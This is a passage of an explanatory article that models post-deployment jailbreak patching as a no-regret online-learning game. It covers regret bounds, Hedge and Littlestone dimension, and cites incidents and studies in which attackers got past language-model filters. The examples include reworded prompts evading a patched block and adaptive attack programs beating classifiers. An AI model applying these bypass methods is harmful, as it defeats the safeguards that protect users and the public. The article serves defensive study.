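# No-regret online learning as a model of patching jailbreaks after deployment

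## What is post-deployment jailbreak patching, and how does online learning describe it?

Post-deployment jailbreak patching means repairing a language model's safeguards after release. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give harmful output that its developer built it to refuse. Developers do not expect to find every jailbreak before release, so they watch for new ones and change the safeguards when one turns up. Online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, studies decision-makers in a similar position, who repeatedly make a choice and then suffer a loss, possibly against a hostile opponent. The theory gives an exact way to state how well such a defender can hope to do. It is still only a model of patching, and nobody seems to have proved an online-learning guarantee for a jailbreak defence in actual use.

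### Filters and the patching cycle

Some jailbreaks present a forbidden request as role-play or in a cipher, and others lead up to it over several harmless-looking turns. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes researchers in Italy who got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing in verse.

A filter is any component that decides whether a prompt gets an answer or a refusal. It can check the prompt or the model's answer, and the model's own training to refuse also counts as a filter. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on filters that check the prompt, because they add little delay and let the answer stream to the user as the model writes it. Developers usually use several layers of defense. Anthropic, for example, combines classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect harmful requests or outputs) with access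 controls, safety training and offline monitoring of past use.

A patch is a change the developer makes to the filter after deployment in response to observed jailbreaks. Patching runs in a cycle: an attack succeeds, someone notices, the developer changes the filter, and attackers try again.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records the first three steps in unusual detail. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to stop dangerous cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and placed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic then suspended access for everyone. By 30 June the company had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over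 99% of cases. The new classifier also produces more false refusals (blocked harmless prompts) during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic adds that the bypass provided little new capability, since several weaker models could do the same work.

In June 2026, IBTimes UK reported an example of the fourth step. Mindgard, a British security startup, found that a slightly altered version of a widely shared prompt made ChatGPT produce gruesome images, and told OpenAI in May. Its researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt. Minor changes to the prompt got round the block, and OpenAI added further measures after press enquiries.

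Outside testers can't always tell whether a patch has worked. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that the UK government's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept the institute from checking the final safeguards.

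### Why developers patch at all

Developers probably need to patch after release, because there is little evidence that anyone can build a filter beforehand that holds against every attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. The original papers had reported an attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain harmful output) near zero for most of these defences. The tuned attacks raised it above 90% for most of the 12.

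Two of the 12 defences show how large the gap can be. Both guard against prompt injection, a related attack that plants instructions in text an AI system reads for a user. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks, but an automated search that proposed prompts, scored the results and revised its proposals succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets, so the results show that these defences can be broken but give little indication of the resources needed to break them.

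Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Self-Evolving Defense*, attacking DeepSeek V4 Flash with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, worked well against fixed attacks. It cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%, and that of adversarial prompts prepared in advance from 25.6% to 8.2%. Le and colleagues then ran two attack programs that query the defended system and use its replies to refine their prompts. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 98% of the time with no defence and 97.9% with Llama Guard 3, while X-Teaming's success rate fell from 50% to 39.9%. With SafeHarbor, a defence that looks up safety rules in a stored memory, the two programs succeeded 93.4% and 35.2% of the time, respectively.

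These figures need some care because Le and colleagues were introducing a defence that updates itself, and their case for it is stronger if fixed guards look weak. Their results on other models are also less lopsided. On Kimi K3, Llama Guard 3 cut X-Teaming's success rate from 28.1% to 15.6%. A fixed filter can therefore be worth having even against an attacker who adapts, but it seldom performs as well as its score on a fixed test would suggest.

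A test on a related problem supports the same conclusion. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) used a fixed detector to catch prompt injections in the pages a web-browsing agent read. The detector blocked 94.53% of the original malicious pages. But when attackers had up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks, the detector lowered their success rate only from 93.55% to 84.18%. Of the 862 successes, 848 came on pages the detector had passed, so the attackers had found gaps in the detector itself.

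Earlier failures of this kind, including a well-regarded defence that outsiders broke within hours of its release, led Peng and colleagues to propose that developers focus on noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them fast. They built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to measure how well that works. Anthropic now takes a similar approach. It says that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model, and that it will keep updating its classifiers as it learns of new techniques. This evidence shows why a developer would want a theory of defenders who keep changing their defence, but it doesn't show that patching succeeds.

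### The repeated game

Online learning describes patching as a repeated game between a player and an adversary. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) sets out the standard form. On each round, the player chooses an action, and the adversary chooses a function that assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to every action. The player suffers the loss of the action it chose, then uses what it observes to choose again.

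For jailbreak patching the player is the defender and the actions are filters. Suppose the defender has N candidate filters, numbered 1 to N, and the game lasts T rounds. In round t:

1. The defender has a filter in place; call its number $I_t$.
2. A prompt arrives, from an attacker or from an ordinary user.
3. The filter lets the prompt through or blocks it, and a loss follows.
4. The defender observes the outcome and may change the filter for round t + 1.

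The loss that filter i would incur on the prompt of round t is $\ell_t(i)$. It is 1 if the filter lets a jailbreak through, c if it blocks a harmless prompt, and 0 if it decides correctly. The number c is between 0 and 1.

People who build updating defences already describe their task in nearly these terms. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) considers a stream of T interactions, some harmless and some hostile, and a memory of safety rules that starts empty and grows as attacks arrive. Le and colleagues also assume that queries arrive one at a time, with future queries unknown.

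Without the cost c, the online learning model would count only missed jailbreaks as losses, so the best filter would refuse every prompt and make the language model unusable. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that attackers who know an existing detector can push its detection rate close to zero, and that harmless prompts that look malicious raise its false alarm rate. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence layer placed between user and model, makes the related point that a defence that suppresses many responses can itself amount to a denial of service.

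Suppose, for example, that out of 1,000 prompts, 980 are harmless, 14 are role-play jailbreaks and 6 are jailbreaks in some encoding such as a cipher. Suppose also that c is 0.05, so letting one jailbreak through is as bad as 20 false refusals.

| Filter | Jailbreaks let through | False refusals | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 980 | 49 |
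| Role-play filter | 6 | 40 | 8 |
| Encoding filter | 14 | 10 | 14.5 |

"Refuse everything" comes last when c is 0.05, but it would come first, with a total loss of 0, if c were zero. The ranking also depends on the share p of prompts that are jailbreaks. The average loss per round is c(1 − p) for refusing everything and p for answering everything, so refusing everything is the better of the two once p exceeds c/(1 + c), here about 4.8%. To set c, a developer must decide how many annoyed users one averted jailbreak is worth. Anthropic had to make a similar judgement when it accepted more false refusals for the patch to Fable 5.

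Le and colleagues instead minimise the share of episodes in which an attack succeeds, while requiring the system's usefulness on legitimate tasks to stay within a set margin of its undefended level. This limit rules out blanket refusal, as a penalty for lost usefulness also does. The penalty is more convenient for the theory because it gives the defender a single number per round to add up.

### Regret

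A defender's total loss means little alone, because it depends on how hard the attackers tried. Online learning therefore compares it with a yardstick, the best fixed filter in hindsight. Regret is the defender's total loss minus the total loss of that filter on the same prompts:

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(I_t)\right] - \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i)$$

Here $\ell_t(I_t)$ is the loss in round t from the filter in place, and the first sum adds these losses over all T rounds. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the defender's own random choices, since many online learning algorithms choose the filter at random with weighted probabilities. The second sum, $\sum_t \ell_t(i)$, is what the defender would have lost by installing filter i at the start and never changing it, and the minimum is the smallest such total across the filters. The usual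 full name for the difference is external regret.

Suppose the defender faces the same 1,000 prompts, starts with the encoding filter, and replaces it with the role-play filter after 300 prompts. In the first 300 prompts, 4 role-play jailbreaks get through and there are 3 false refusals. In the remaining 700, 4 encoded jailbreaks get through and there are 28 false refusals. The total loss is 8 + 31 × 0.05 = 9.55. Using the role-play filter throughout, the best single choice in the table, would have given a loss of 8, so the regret is 1.55. Regret can also be negative, because a defender who switches at the right time can have a lower total loss than any single filter used throughout.

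The yardstick is chosen from a set of filters called the comparator class. In the example the class has four filters, and the result depends heavily on which four. Suppose the class also had a fifth filter, which blocks whatever either the role-play filter or the encoding filter blocks. If those two never block the same harmless prompt, the combined filter lets no jailbreaks through and blocks 50 harmless prompts, for a loss of 2.5. The defender's regret would then be 7.05, even though its own performance hasn't changed. A small regret therefore doesn't show that a defender did well if the comparator class has no good filters.

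A defender is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round, its average gap to the best fixed filter, tends to zero. For example, if regret equals the square root of the number of rounds, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. A defender can meet this definition and still let jailbreaks through indefinitely. If the best fixed filter lets through 6 jailbreaks in every 1,000 prompts, a no-regret defender may keep doing about as badly.

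### Attackers, and the equilibrium alternative

An oblivious attacker's prompts do not depend on what the defender has done. For example, an attacker might work through an old public list of jailbreaks regardless of the results. A fixed test set is also oblivious, such as the one in the AlcaTRAz experiments, whose attack prompts were prepared without regard to the defence. An adaptive attacker's prompts may depend on the defender's past filters and decisions. The Mindgard researchers were adaptive because they changed their wording after the block. AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming are also adaptive.

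When the attacker adapts to earlier filters, the loss in round $t$ depends on those filters, $I_1, \dots, I_{t-1}$, as well as on the current one. Arora and colleagues point out that regret has its simple meaning only when the attacker is oblivious. Against an adaptive attacker, the second half of the regret formula measures the fixed filter's loss on prompts that the attacker wrote in response to other filters.

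Regret is one way to judge a defender. An older approach, from game theory, is to find an equilibrium defence, which is a fixed, possibly randomised defence that minimises the worst-case expected loss per round over a stated set of attacks. That minimum loss is called the value of the game.

Suppose a defender can run only one of two filters on each prompt, and an attacker has two kinds of jailbreak. Filter A stops every jailbreak of the first kind and none of the second, while filter B stops half of the first kind and all of the second. Ignoring false refusals, a defender who always runs A loses 1 per round to an attacker who always sends the second kind, and one who always runs B loses an average of 0.5 per round to the first kind. If the defender instead picks a filter at random for each prompt, choosing A with probability 1/3, the first kind succeeds with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3,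 and the second also succeeds with probability 1/3. The attacker gains nothing by preferring either kind, and any other mixture would make the defender's worst case higher. This mixture is therefore the equilibrium defence, and the value of the game is 1/3. The defender must know both kinds of jailbreak beforehand to calculate it, and a third kind that neither filter stops would succeed every time.

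### What the translation assumes

Treating patching as this game requires several assumptions. The defender must be able to observe its losses, so it has to find out after each round whether the prompt was a jailbreak and whether the filter handled it correctly. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can detect a harmful output after it has reached the user, though not while the model is producing it. Le and colleagues use a second language model call to read and label the finished exchange. To use the formula for learning, the defender would also like to know what the other filters would have done. Theorists call this full information, and they use the term bandit feedback when the defender sees only the loss of its own filter. A developer who stores prompts is fairly close to full information, since it can run any candidate filter on them later, provided somebody has labelled them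 correctly.

The losses must also add up, so ten jailbreaks count ten times as much as one. Counting every jailbreak as a loss of 1 is a simplification, since the theory allows any loss between 0 and 1. A defender could keep 1 for the gravest cases and score the rest lower. Anthropic's draft severity scale, for instance, has five bands from "informational" to "critical", each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If Anthropic has described the Fable 5 bypass fairly, it would have counted as a very small loss under such a scoring.

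The analyst must also fix the comparator class in advance, but in practice a patch often produces a filter that did not exist when the game began. The usual remedy is to start with a class that contains every filter the developer might build. If a filter is a choice of which rules to switch on from a list of 20, the class has $2^{20}$ members, a little over a million.

Finally, we have to define a round. It can be a single prompt, in which case the defender can in principle change the filter after every message. It can also be the interval between patches, in which case the round's loss is the average loss over all prompts that arrive in that interval. These definitions give very different values of T, the number of rounds. Anthropic took 18 days after the export-control order to announce its new classifier, and at that pace a year has about 20 rounds under the second definition.

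## What do regret bounds promise a defender who updates after every attack?

A regret bound limits how much more a defender can lose than the best fixed filter in its comparator class. It holds for every sequence of prompts, even one that an attacker chose, and requires no assumptions about how common jailbreaks are or what they look like. The bound depends mainly on the number of filters in the class and the number of rounds. Plausible values of these can make it very low or too high to be useful.

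### When one filter is perfect

The easiest case is one in which some filter in the class never errs: it blocks every jailbreak that will ever arrive and no harmless prompt. The defender knows that this filter is among the N candidates but doesn't know which one it is. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, analysed a method for this case, the halving algorithm:

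1. Start with a list of all N filters.
2. When a prompt arrives, run every listed filter on it and do what the majority would do.
3. On learning whether the prompt was a jailbreak, strike off every filter that judged it wrongly.

Whenever the defender errs, at least half of the listed filters voted for the wrong decision, and the defender removes them all. After $M$ errors, at most $N/2^M$ filters remain. The perfect filter always stays on the list, so $N/2^M$ is at least 1, which gives the bound $M \le \log_2 N$.

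With N = 1,000 filters, the first error cuts the list to at most 500, and each further error cuts it again, to at most 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and finally 1. The defender therefore makes at most 9 errors, counting both missed jailbreaks and false refusals, no matter how many prompts arrive.

This result depends on the vote. A more obvious way to patch is to install any filter that would have handled all past prompts correctly and replace it when it fails. *Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025) shows that this defender can make as many as N − 1 errors, here 999, because each failure may rule out only the filter that was in place. A developer who adjusts a filter until it stops every known jailbreak, then waits for the next one, is doing roughly this.

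Littlestone adds that the same bound holds if the defender revises its list only after its own errors, so a developer who patches only after failures has the same guarantee. Littlestone also notes that the bound doesn't determine when the errors will occur. Because an attacker could send one familiar prompt for years before turning to prompts on which the remaining filters disagree, a long period without errors is no evidence that the list has shrunk to the perfect filter.

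### When every filter makes mistakes

The record of fixed filters against determined attackers gives little reason to expect a perfect one. Without a perfect filter, the halving algorithm fails because every filter eventually errs and is removed. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, solved this problem by reducing a filter's influence after an error instead of removing the filter. Each filter starts with a weight of 1, and the defender follows the decision with more total weight. After an error, the defender multiplies the weight of every filter that was wrong by a fixed number β between 0 and 1.

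Take β = 1/2. When the defender errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and that part shrinks by half, so the total falls to three quarters of its former value or less. A filter that has made m errors still has a weight of at least $(1/2)^m$. After M errors by the defender, then, $N(3/4)^M$ is at least $(1/2)^m$, which rearranges to

$$M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 N).$$

Suppose that 10,000 prompts include 200 jailbreaks, and that the best of 1,000 filters misses 80 of them and blocks no harmless prompts. The bound then allows the defender about 217 errors, more than the 200 it would make by answering everything. Values of β closer to 1 lower the multiplier of m towards 2 but raise the multiplier of $\log_2 N$. To get the multiplier of m below 2, the defender has to randomize its decisions.

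### Why the defender has to randomise

Suppose a defender can run only one of two filters on each prompt, a role-play filter or an encoding filter, and chooses between them by a fixed rule that depends on what has happened so far. An attacker who knows the rule can predict which filter will run and send a jailbreak that only the other one would block, such as a role-play prompt when the encoding filter is running. The defender then loses 1 in every round, for a total of T after T rounds. Exactly one of the two filters fails on each prompt, so the losses of the two fixed filters add up to T, and the better one loses at most T/2. The defender's regret is therefore at least T/2, or 5,000 after 10,000 rounds.

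This defender therefore isn't no-regret, and switching to another deterministic updating rule doesn't help, because the attacker can run the same calculation on that rule. He can write out the whole list of prompts beforehand, without watching the defender. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) credits the underlying observation to the information theorist Thomas Cover, who made it in 1965.

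If the defender instead draws its filter at random, the attacker cannot be sure which jailbreak will get through. With two such filters, the worst-case regret is much lower. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) calculate in *How to Use Expert Advice* that the best randomised strategy has a worst-case regret of about $\sqrt{T/2\pi}$, or about 40 after 10,000 rounds.

Randomising works only if the attacker commits to a prompt before the draw. He may know the probabilities, as Freund and Schapire (1997) allow in their version of the game in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, but he must not know the result. A developer who draws a filter on Monday and keeps it all week is running a fixed filter against that week's attackers, so the draw has to be fresh for each prompt. But fresh draws also give an attacker a new chance each time he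 resubmits the same jailbreak. If the filters that would let it through have a combined probability of one tenth, he will need about ten tries on average, unless the defender's weights shift in the meantime. The theory counts each success as one more loss and gives no separate protection against an attacker who wants a harmful answer only once.

### Hedge and its bound

The standard randomised method is exponential weights, which Freund and Schapire introduced under the name Hedge. It generalises the weighted vote to any losses between 0 and 1, so it can handle a false refusal that costs c as well as a missed jailbreak that costs 1. Before the game the defender picks a learning rate η, a positive number that sets how sharply it reacts to a loss. It then proceeds as follows:

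1. Give every filter i a starting weight $w_1(i) = 1$.
2. In round t, draw filter i with probability $p_t(i) = w_t(i)/W_t$, where $W_t$ is the sum of all the weights.
3. After the round, work out the loss $\ell_t(i)$ that each filter would have had on that prompt.
4. Set $w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i)\,e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)}$, and go to the next round.

A patch in this scheme is a shift of probability between filters that already exist. Step 3 requires full information.

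The proof follows the total weight, as before. Write $\bar\ell_t$ for the defender's expected loss in round t, which is the average of the filters' losses under the probabilities $p_t$. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma,

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_{i} p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)} \le e^{-\eta \bar\ell_t + \eta^2/8}.$$

Let L be the defender's total expected loss over T rounds and L* the total loss of the best fixed filter. Multiplying the inequality over all rounds, and using the fact that the final total is at least the final weight of the best filter, gives

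$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le W_{T+1} \le N\,e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging,

$$L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is large if the defender learns too slowly, and the second is large if it overreacts to single rounds. The two are equal, and their sum is smallest, when $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$. With that choice,

$$L \le L^* + \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

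Ben-David and colleagues give the bound in this form. For N = 1,000 and T = 10,000, the learning rate is about 0.074, so a filter that misses a jailbreak loses about 7% of its weight. The table lists the bound for several cases.

| Filters (N) | Rounds (T) | Extra loss over the best filter, at most | Per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 186 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 372 | 0.9 |
| 1,048,576 | 10,000 | 263 | 2.6 |
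| 1,000 | 20 | 8.3 | 42 |

Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the bound on total extra loss and halves the bound per round. The number of filters has little effect because the bound depends only on its logarithm. The third row covers every filter that can be made by switching each of 20 rules on or off, and having about a thousand times as many candidates raises the bound by less than 50%.

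The last row shows that the guarantee is weak if a round is the interval between two patches. A year may then have about 20 rounds, and the defender could lose 42 percentage points more per round than the best fixed filter. Reducing that gap to 1 point takes about 34,500 rounds, or some 1,700 years at that rate. Collecting millions of prompts in each interval doesn't help, because the bound has to hold even if an attacker makes every interval different from the last. Hedge's guarantee is therefore useful only to a defender that reweights its filters automatically, after every prompt or nearly every prompt.

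Nobody can improve this worst-case bound by much. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can beat the constant in front of the square root when N and T are both large. Their proof uses filters that decide by coin flip and prompts whose correct labels are also set by coin flip. Any defender gets half of these prompts wrong on average, but the luckiest of 1,000 such filters will beat one half by about the amount of the bound. Part of the defender's regret therefore comes from not knowing in advance which filter would be lucky.

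The learning rate above depends on T, which a developer won't know. The usual remedy is to guess T, then double the guess and restart the weights whenever the game runs longer. This raises the bound by a constant factor. The bound also holds when the prompts depend on the defender's earlier filters, although the best fixed filter is then a doubtful benchmark, for the reason Arora and colleagues give. Freund and Schapire add that Hedge's average loss per round can exceed the value of the game only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

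### A sharper bound when jailbreaks are rare

If 200 of 10,000 prompts are jailbreaks and the best of 1,000 filters loses 80, Hedge's bound is 80 + 186 = 266, which is worse than the 200 lost by answering every prompt. The worst-case guarantee is this weak because it allows for losses in every round, whereas most real prompts are harmless and most filters answer them correctly.

Freund and Schapire have a second bound that takes account of this. If the defender knows in advance that the best filter will lose no more than some amount $\tilde L$, it can choose the learning rate so that

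$$L \le L^* + \sqrt{2 \tilde L \ln N} + \ln N.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of rounds. With $\tilde L$ = 80 and N = 1,000, the extra loss is at most 33 + 7 = 40, for a total of about 120, well below the 200 of a defender who answers everything. The total would stay at 120 if the same 80 losses were spread over a million prompts. To get this bound, the defender has to cut a filter's weight by about 29% for each missed jailbreak, instead of 7%. When $\tilde L$ is zero, the bound is $\ln N$, or about 7 expected losses, slightly better than the halving algorithm's 9.

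A developer can't know beforehand how well its best filter will do, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that it can start with a low guess for $\tilde L$ and raise it as losses mount, with regret larger by only a small constant factor. The sharper bound is probably more relevant to jailbreak patching, but it is useful only if the class contains a good filter. If the best filter misses 190 of the 200 jailbreaks, the bound on the defender's loss is about 248, and the defender would again do better to answer everything.

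### When the best filter changes

A single fixed filter may be a poor benchmark for jailbreak defense, because attackers keep changing methods, for example from role-play to ciphers. Ordinary exponential weights can respond slowly to such a change. A filter that was useless for the first 5,000 prompts may have almost no weight left when it becomes the best one, and it needs many rounds to regain it.

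Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy is to stop reducing a filter's weight once it falls below a small share of the total. Suppose the prompts fall into s successive periods, each with its own best filter. Even if the defender doesn't know how many periods there are or when they begin, it makes at most a constant times the sum of $s \log N$ and the errors that each period's best filter makes in that period. With 1,000 filters, β = 1/2 and a floor at a hundred-thousandth of the total weight, the defender makes at most about 43 errors in each new period, plus about 2.5 for every error of that period's best filter.

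These numbers are for the deterministic version, so the factor above 2 applies again. They give a rough idea of how many errors a change of tactics can add. If attackers find a new style of jailbreak every month, and for each style the class already contains a filter that stops it perfectly, the defender makes at most about 520 errors a year. This condition is demanding, because a filter for next month's style must already be in the class.

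### Infinite classes and the Littlestone dimension

The bounds so far depend on the number of filters in the class, which is enormous for the filters that developers train. A classifier with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. The halving bound would then be 16 billion errors, and Hedge's bound would not rule out a loss in every round until about 5.5 billion prompts had arrived. If a filter has a parameter that can take any value on a continuous scale, the class is infinite and these bounds give no guarantee.

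Counting filters exaggerates the difficulty, because many filters may differ in ways that an attacker can't exploit. For example, a class of blocklists in which each filter blocks exactly one prompt has as many filters as there are possible prompts. But a defender who answers everything until the first jailbreak arrives, and then blocks that prompt, makes only one error.

Littlestone found the right measure, now called the Littlestone dimension. Its definition uses a mistake tree, a branching diagram with a prompt at each fork. One branch from each fork is for the case where the prompt is harmless, and the other is for the case where it is a jailbreak. Each path from top to bottom is therefore a sequence of prompts with their correct labels. The tree counts only if, for every path, some filter in the class labels the whole sequence correctly. The Littlestone dimension d of the class is the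 number of forks on each path in the largest complete tree that meets this condition.

An attacker can use the tree to choose his prompts. He sends the prompt at the top, sees what the defender does, and follows the branch on which that decision was wrong to the next prompt. After d rounds the defender has made d errors, and some filter in the class has made none. A real attacker can't relabel a prompt after sending it, so at each fork he needs both a jailbreak and a harmless prompt that the filters treat alike.

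Littlestone also proved the converse, that a defender can always limit its errors to d if some filter is perfect. For each prompt, the defender splits the remaining filters into those that would block it and those that would answer it, then follows the group with the larger Littlestone dimension, even if that group has fewer members. Every error then lowers the dimension of the remaining filters by at least one. If an error left the dimension at d, both groups must have had trees of depth d, and putting the current prompt on top of those two trees would give a tree of depth d + 1, which by definition doesn't exist. Randomising helps little here, since Ben-David and colleagues show that an attacker can still force d/2 expected errors.

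A tree of depth d has $2^d$ paths, each of which needs its own filter, so d is never more than $\log_2 N$, and it can be far less. Blocklists with exactly k entries have dimension k, even if there are infinitely many possible prompts. Blocklists can still be a poor defence. If a jailbreak has a million working rewordings, a blocklist that stops them all needs a million entries, and the bound guarantees only that the defender will make at most a million errors. Mindgard's researchers needed only minor changes to get round OpenAI's block, so such long lists seem realistic.

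When no filter is perfect, Ben-David and colleagues show that the best achievable regret lies between $\sqrt{dT/8}$ and $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,d\,T \ln T}$. With d = 10 and T = 10,000, that is between 112 and 679. To prove the upper bound, they replace the infinite class with a finite one. For every choice of at most d rounds out of T, they build an artificial filter that follows Littlestone's method except in the chosen rounds, where it does the opposite. Every filter in the original class agrees with one of these on the prompts that arrive, so it is enough to run Hedge on the artificial filters. There can be as many as $T^d$ of them, or $10^{40}$ in the example, which is too many to run, so the construction proves that a good defender exists but doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

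*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) closed the gap between the two figures by showing that the optimal regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{dT}$. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives the corresponding result for cases where the best filter makes few errors. If that filter makes $k$ errors, the defender's optimal expected number of errors is $k$ plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{kd} + d$. This bound has the same form as the sharper bound for Hedge, with $d$ in place of $\ln N$.

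### Filters with a continuous score

Many filters give each prompt a score between 0 and 1 and block it if the score reaches a threshold. If the score is fixed and the defender can only move the threshold, the class of possible filters has infinite Littlestone dimension, even though it seems about as simple as such a class could be.

Sutherland and Hu describe the attack that shows this. The attacker always sends a prompt whose score is halfway between the highest-scoring harmless prompt so far and the lowest-scoring jailbreak so far. If the defender blocks it, the prompt turns out to be harmless, and if the defender answers it, it turns out to be a jailbreak. Four rounds might go like this:

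| Round | Score | Defender's decision | Truth | Thresholds still perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Block | Harmless | above 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Answer | Jailbreak | above 0.5, up to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Answer | Jailbreak | above 0.5, up to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | Block | Harmless | above 0.5625, up to 0.625 |

Each round halves the range of thresholds that classify every prompt so far correctly, but the range never becomes empty. The defender errs in every round, while some fixed threshold would have made no errors. Randomising only halves the number of errors, because the attacker can choose each prompt at the midpoint of the remaining range and toss a coin to decide whether it will be harmless or a jailbreak. Any defender is then wrong half the time on average, even if the attacker can't see its decisions.

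The same class is very easy to learn if prompts arrive at random from a fixed source. Suppose again that a perfect threshold exists, and that the defender blocks anything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring jailbreak it has seen. After m prompts, the defender misjudges the next one only if it is a jailbreak that scores lower than all the earlier jailbreaks. Each of the m + 1 prompts is equally likely to be the lowest-scoring jailbreak, so the probability of an error is at most 1/(m + 1), or 0.1% after 999 prompts. The class's VC dimension, the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn from random samples, is 1. A filter's good record on randomly sampled traffic therefore doesn't guarantee low regret against prompts that someone has chosen.

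It is hard to see how anyone could write prompts precisely enough to sustain this attack. By round 20, the attacker needs a prompt, either a jailbreak or a harmless one as required, whose score falls in an interval less than a millionth wide. Computers also store scores with finite precision, and the usual 32-bit format has about a billion values between 0 and 1, so the halving must stop after about 30 errors. The infinite dimension is best read as a sign that no guarantee is possible unless something limits the attacker's precision.

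One such limit is to round the score. With 1,000 levels there are only 1,001 different thresholds, and the earlier bounds apply almost unchanged. The defender makes at most 9 errors if one of those thresholds is perfect, and suffers at most about 186 more losses than the best of them over 10,000 rounds if none is. But regret is now measured only against the rounded thresholds. If attackers can get jailbreaks the same rounded score as harmless prompts, even the best of these thresholds will do badly, and a defender with low regret may do just as badly.

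Ben-David and colleagues instead require a margin. They count a fixed filter as wrong on a prompt if it decides wrongly, or if its score is within some distance μ of the cut-off, even when the decision is correct. With μ = 0.01, the halving attack forces only about five errors before the remaining gap is too narrow for any threshold to keep that margin on both sides.

The same idea works for a much richer class of filters, which represent a prompt as a list of numbers (a vector of length at most 1) and block it if a weighted sum of those numbers is positive. The dimension is then at most $1/\mu^2$, however many numbers the list contains. With μ = 0.1, a defender makes at most 100 errors if some filter in the class judges every prompt correctly by a margin of at least 0.1. If none does, the bound on the extra errors is about 2,100 over 10,000 prompts, or 21 per 100. Over a million prompts,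 it falls to 2.6 per 100.

The margin loosens the guarantee, because the best fixed filter's loss now includes correct decisions close to the boundary as well as errors. Ordinary traffic may contain few such cases. But a search program that edits a jailbreak until it just gets past the filter will tend to produce prompts near the boundary, and each of those raises the total loss that the guarantee allows the defender.

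## How does this promise differ from that of a defence trained to a fixed equilibrium?

An equilibrium defence limits the expected loss on every prompt from the first round, while a no-regret defender limits only its total loss over many rounds. The equilibrium guarantee needs no reports of past attacks, but it covers only the attacks that the developer allowed for in advance. Against those attacks, a no-regret defender's average loss is almost as low in the worst case, and it can be much lower if attackers don't choose the most damaging mixture of attacks. Neither approach helps against an attack that every available filter misses.

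### The equilibrium guarantee

Let $M(i,j)$ be the loss that filter i suffers from attack j, and suppose the defender draws filter i with probability $p(i)$, afresh for every prompt. In this notation, the value of the game is

$$v = \min_{p}\,\max_{j}\,\sum_{i} p(i)\,M(i,j)$$

An equilibrium defence picks filters with the probabilities that achieve this minimum, so every attack in the set causes an expected loss of at most v in every round. As with Hedge, attackers may know the probabilities but not which filter is drawn. John von Neumann's minmax theorem shows that no defender can guarantee a lower expected loss than v, because some mixture of attacks makes every filter lose at least v on average.

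Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, list three difficulties with playing this way. The defender may not know M, M may be too large for linear programming, the usual method, and the opponent may not be truly hostile, in which case the defender could have lost much less than v. For a language model, M would need a row for every possible filter and a column for every possible prompt, so nobody can write it down. Developers who want an equilibrium defence have to approximate it by training.

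### A self-play system with a safety theorem

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, attempt this. They object to patching because the defender is always behind the latest attack, and they propose to train attacker and defender together before release. One language model plays both roles:

1. The attacker receives a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless. It rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious.
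2. The defender, which is the same model under different instructions, answers the rewritten prompt.
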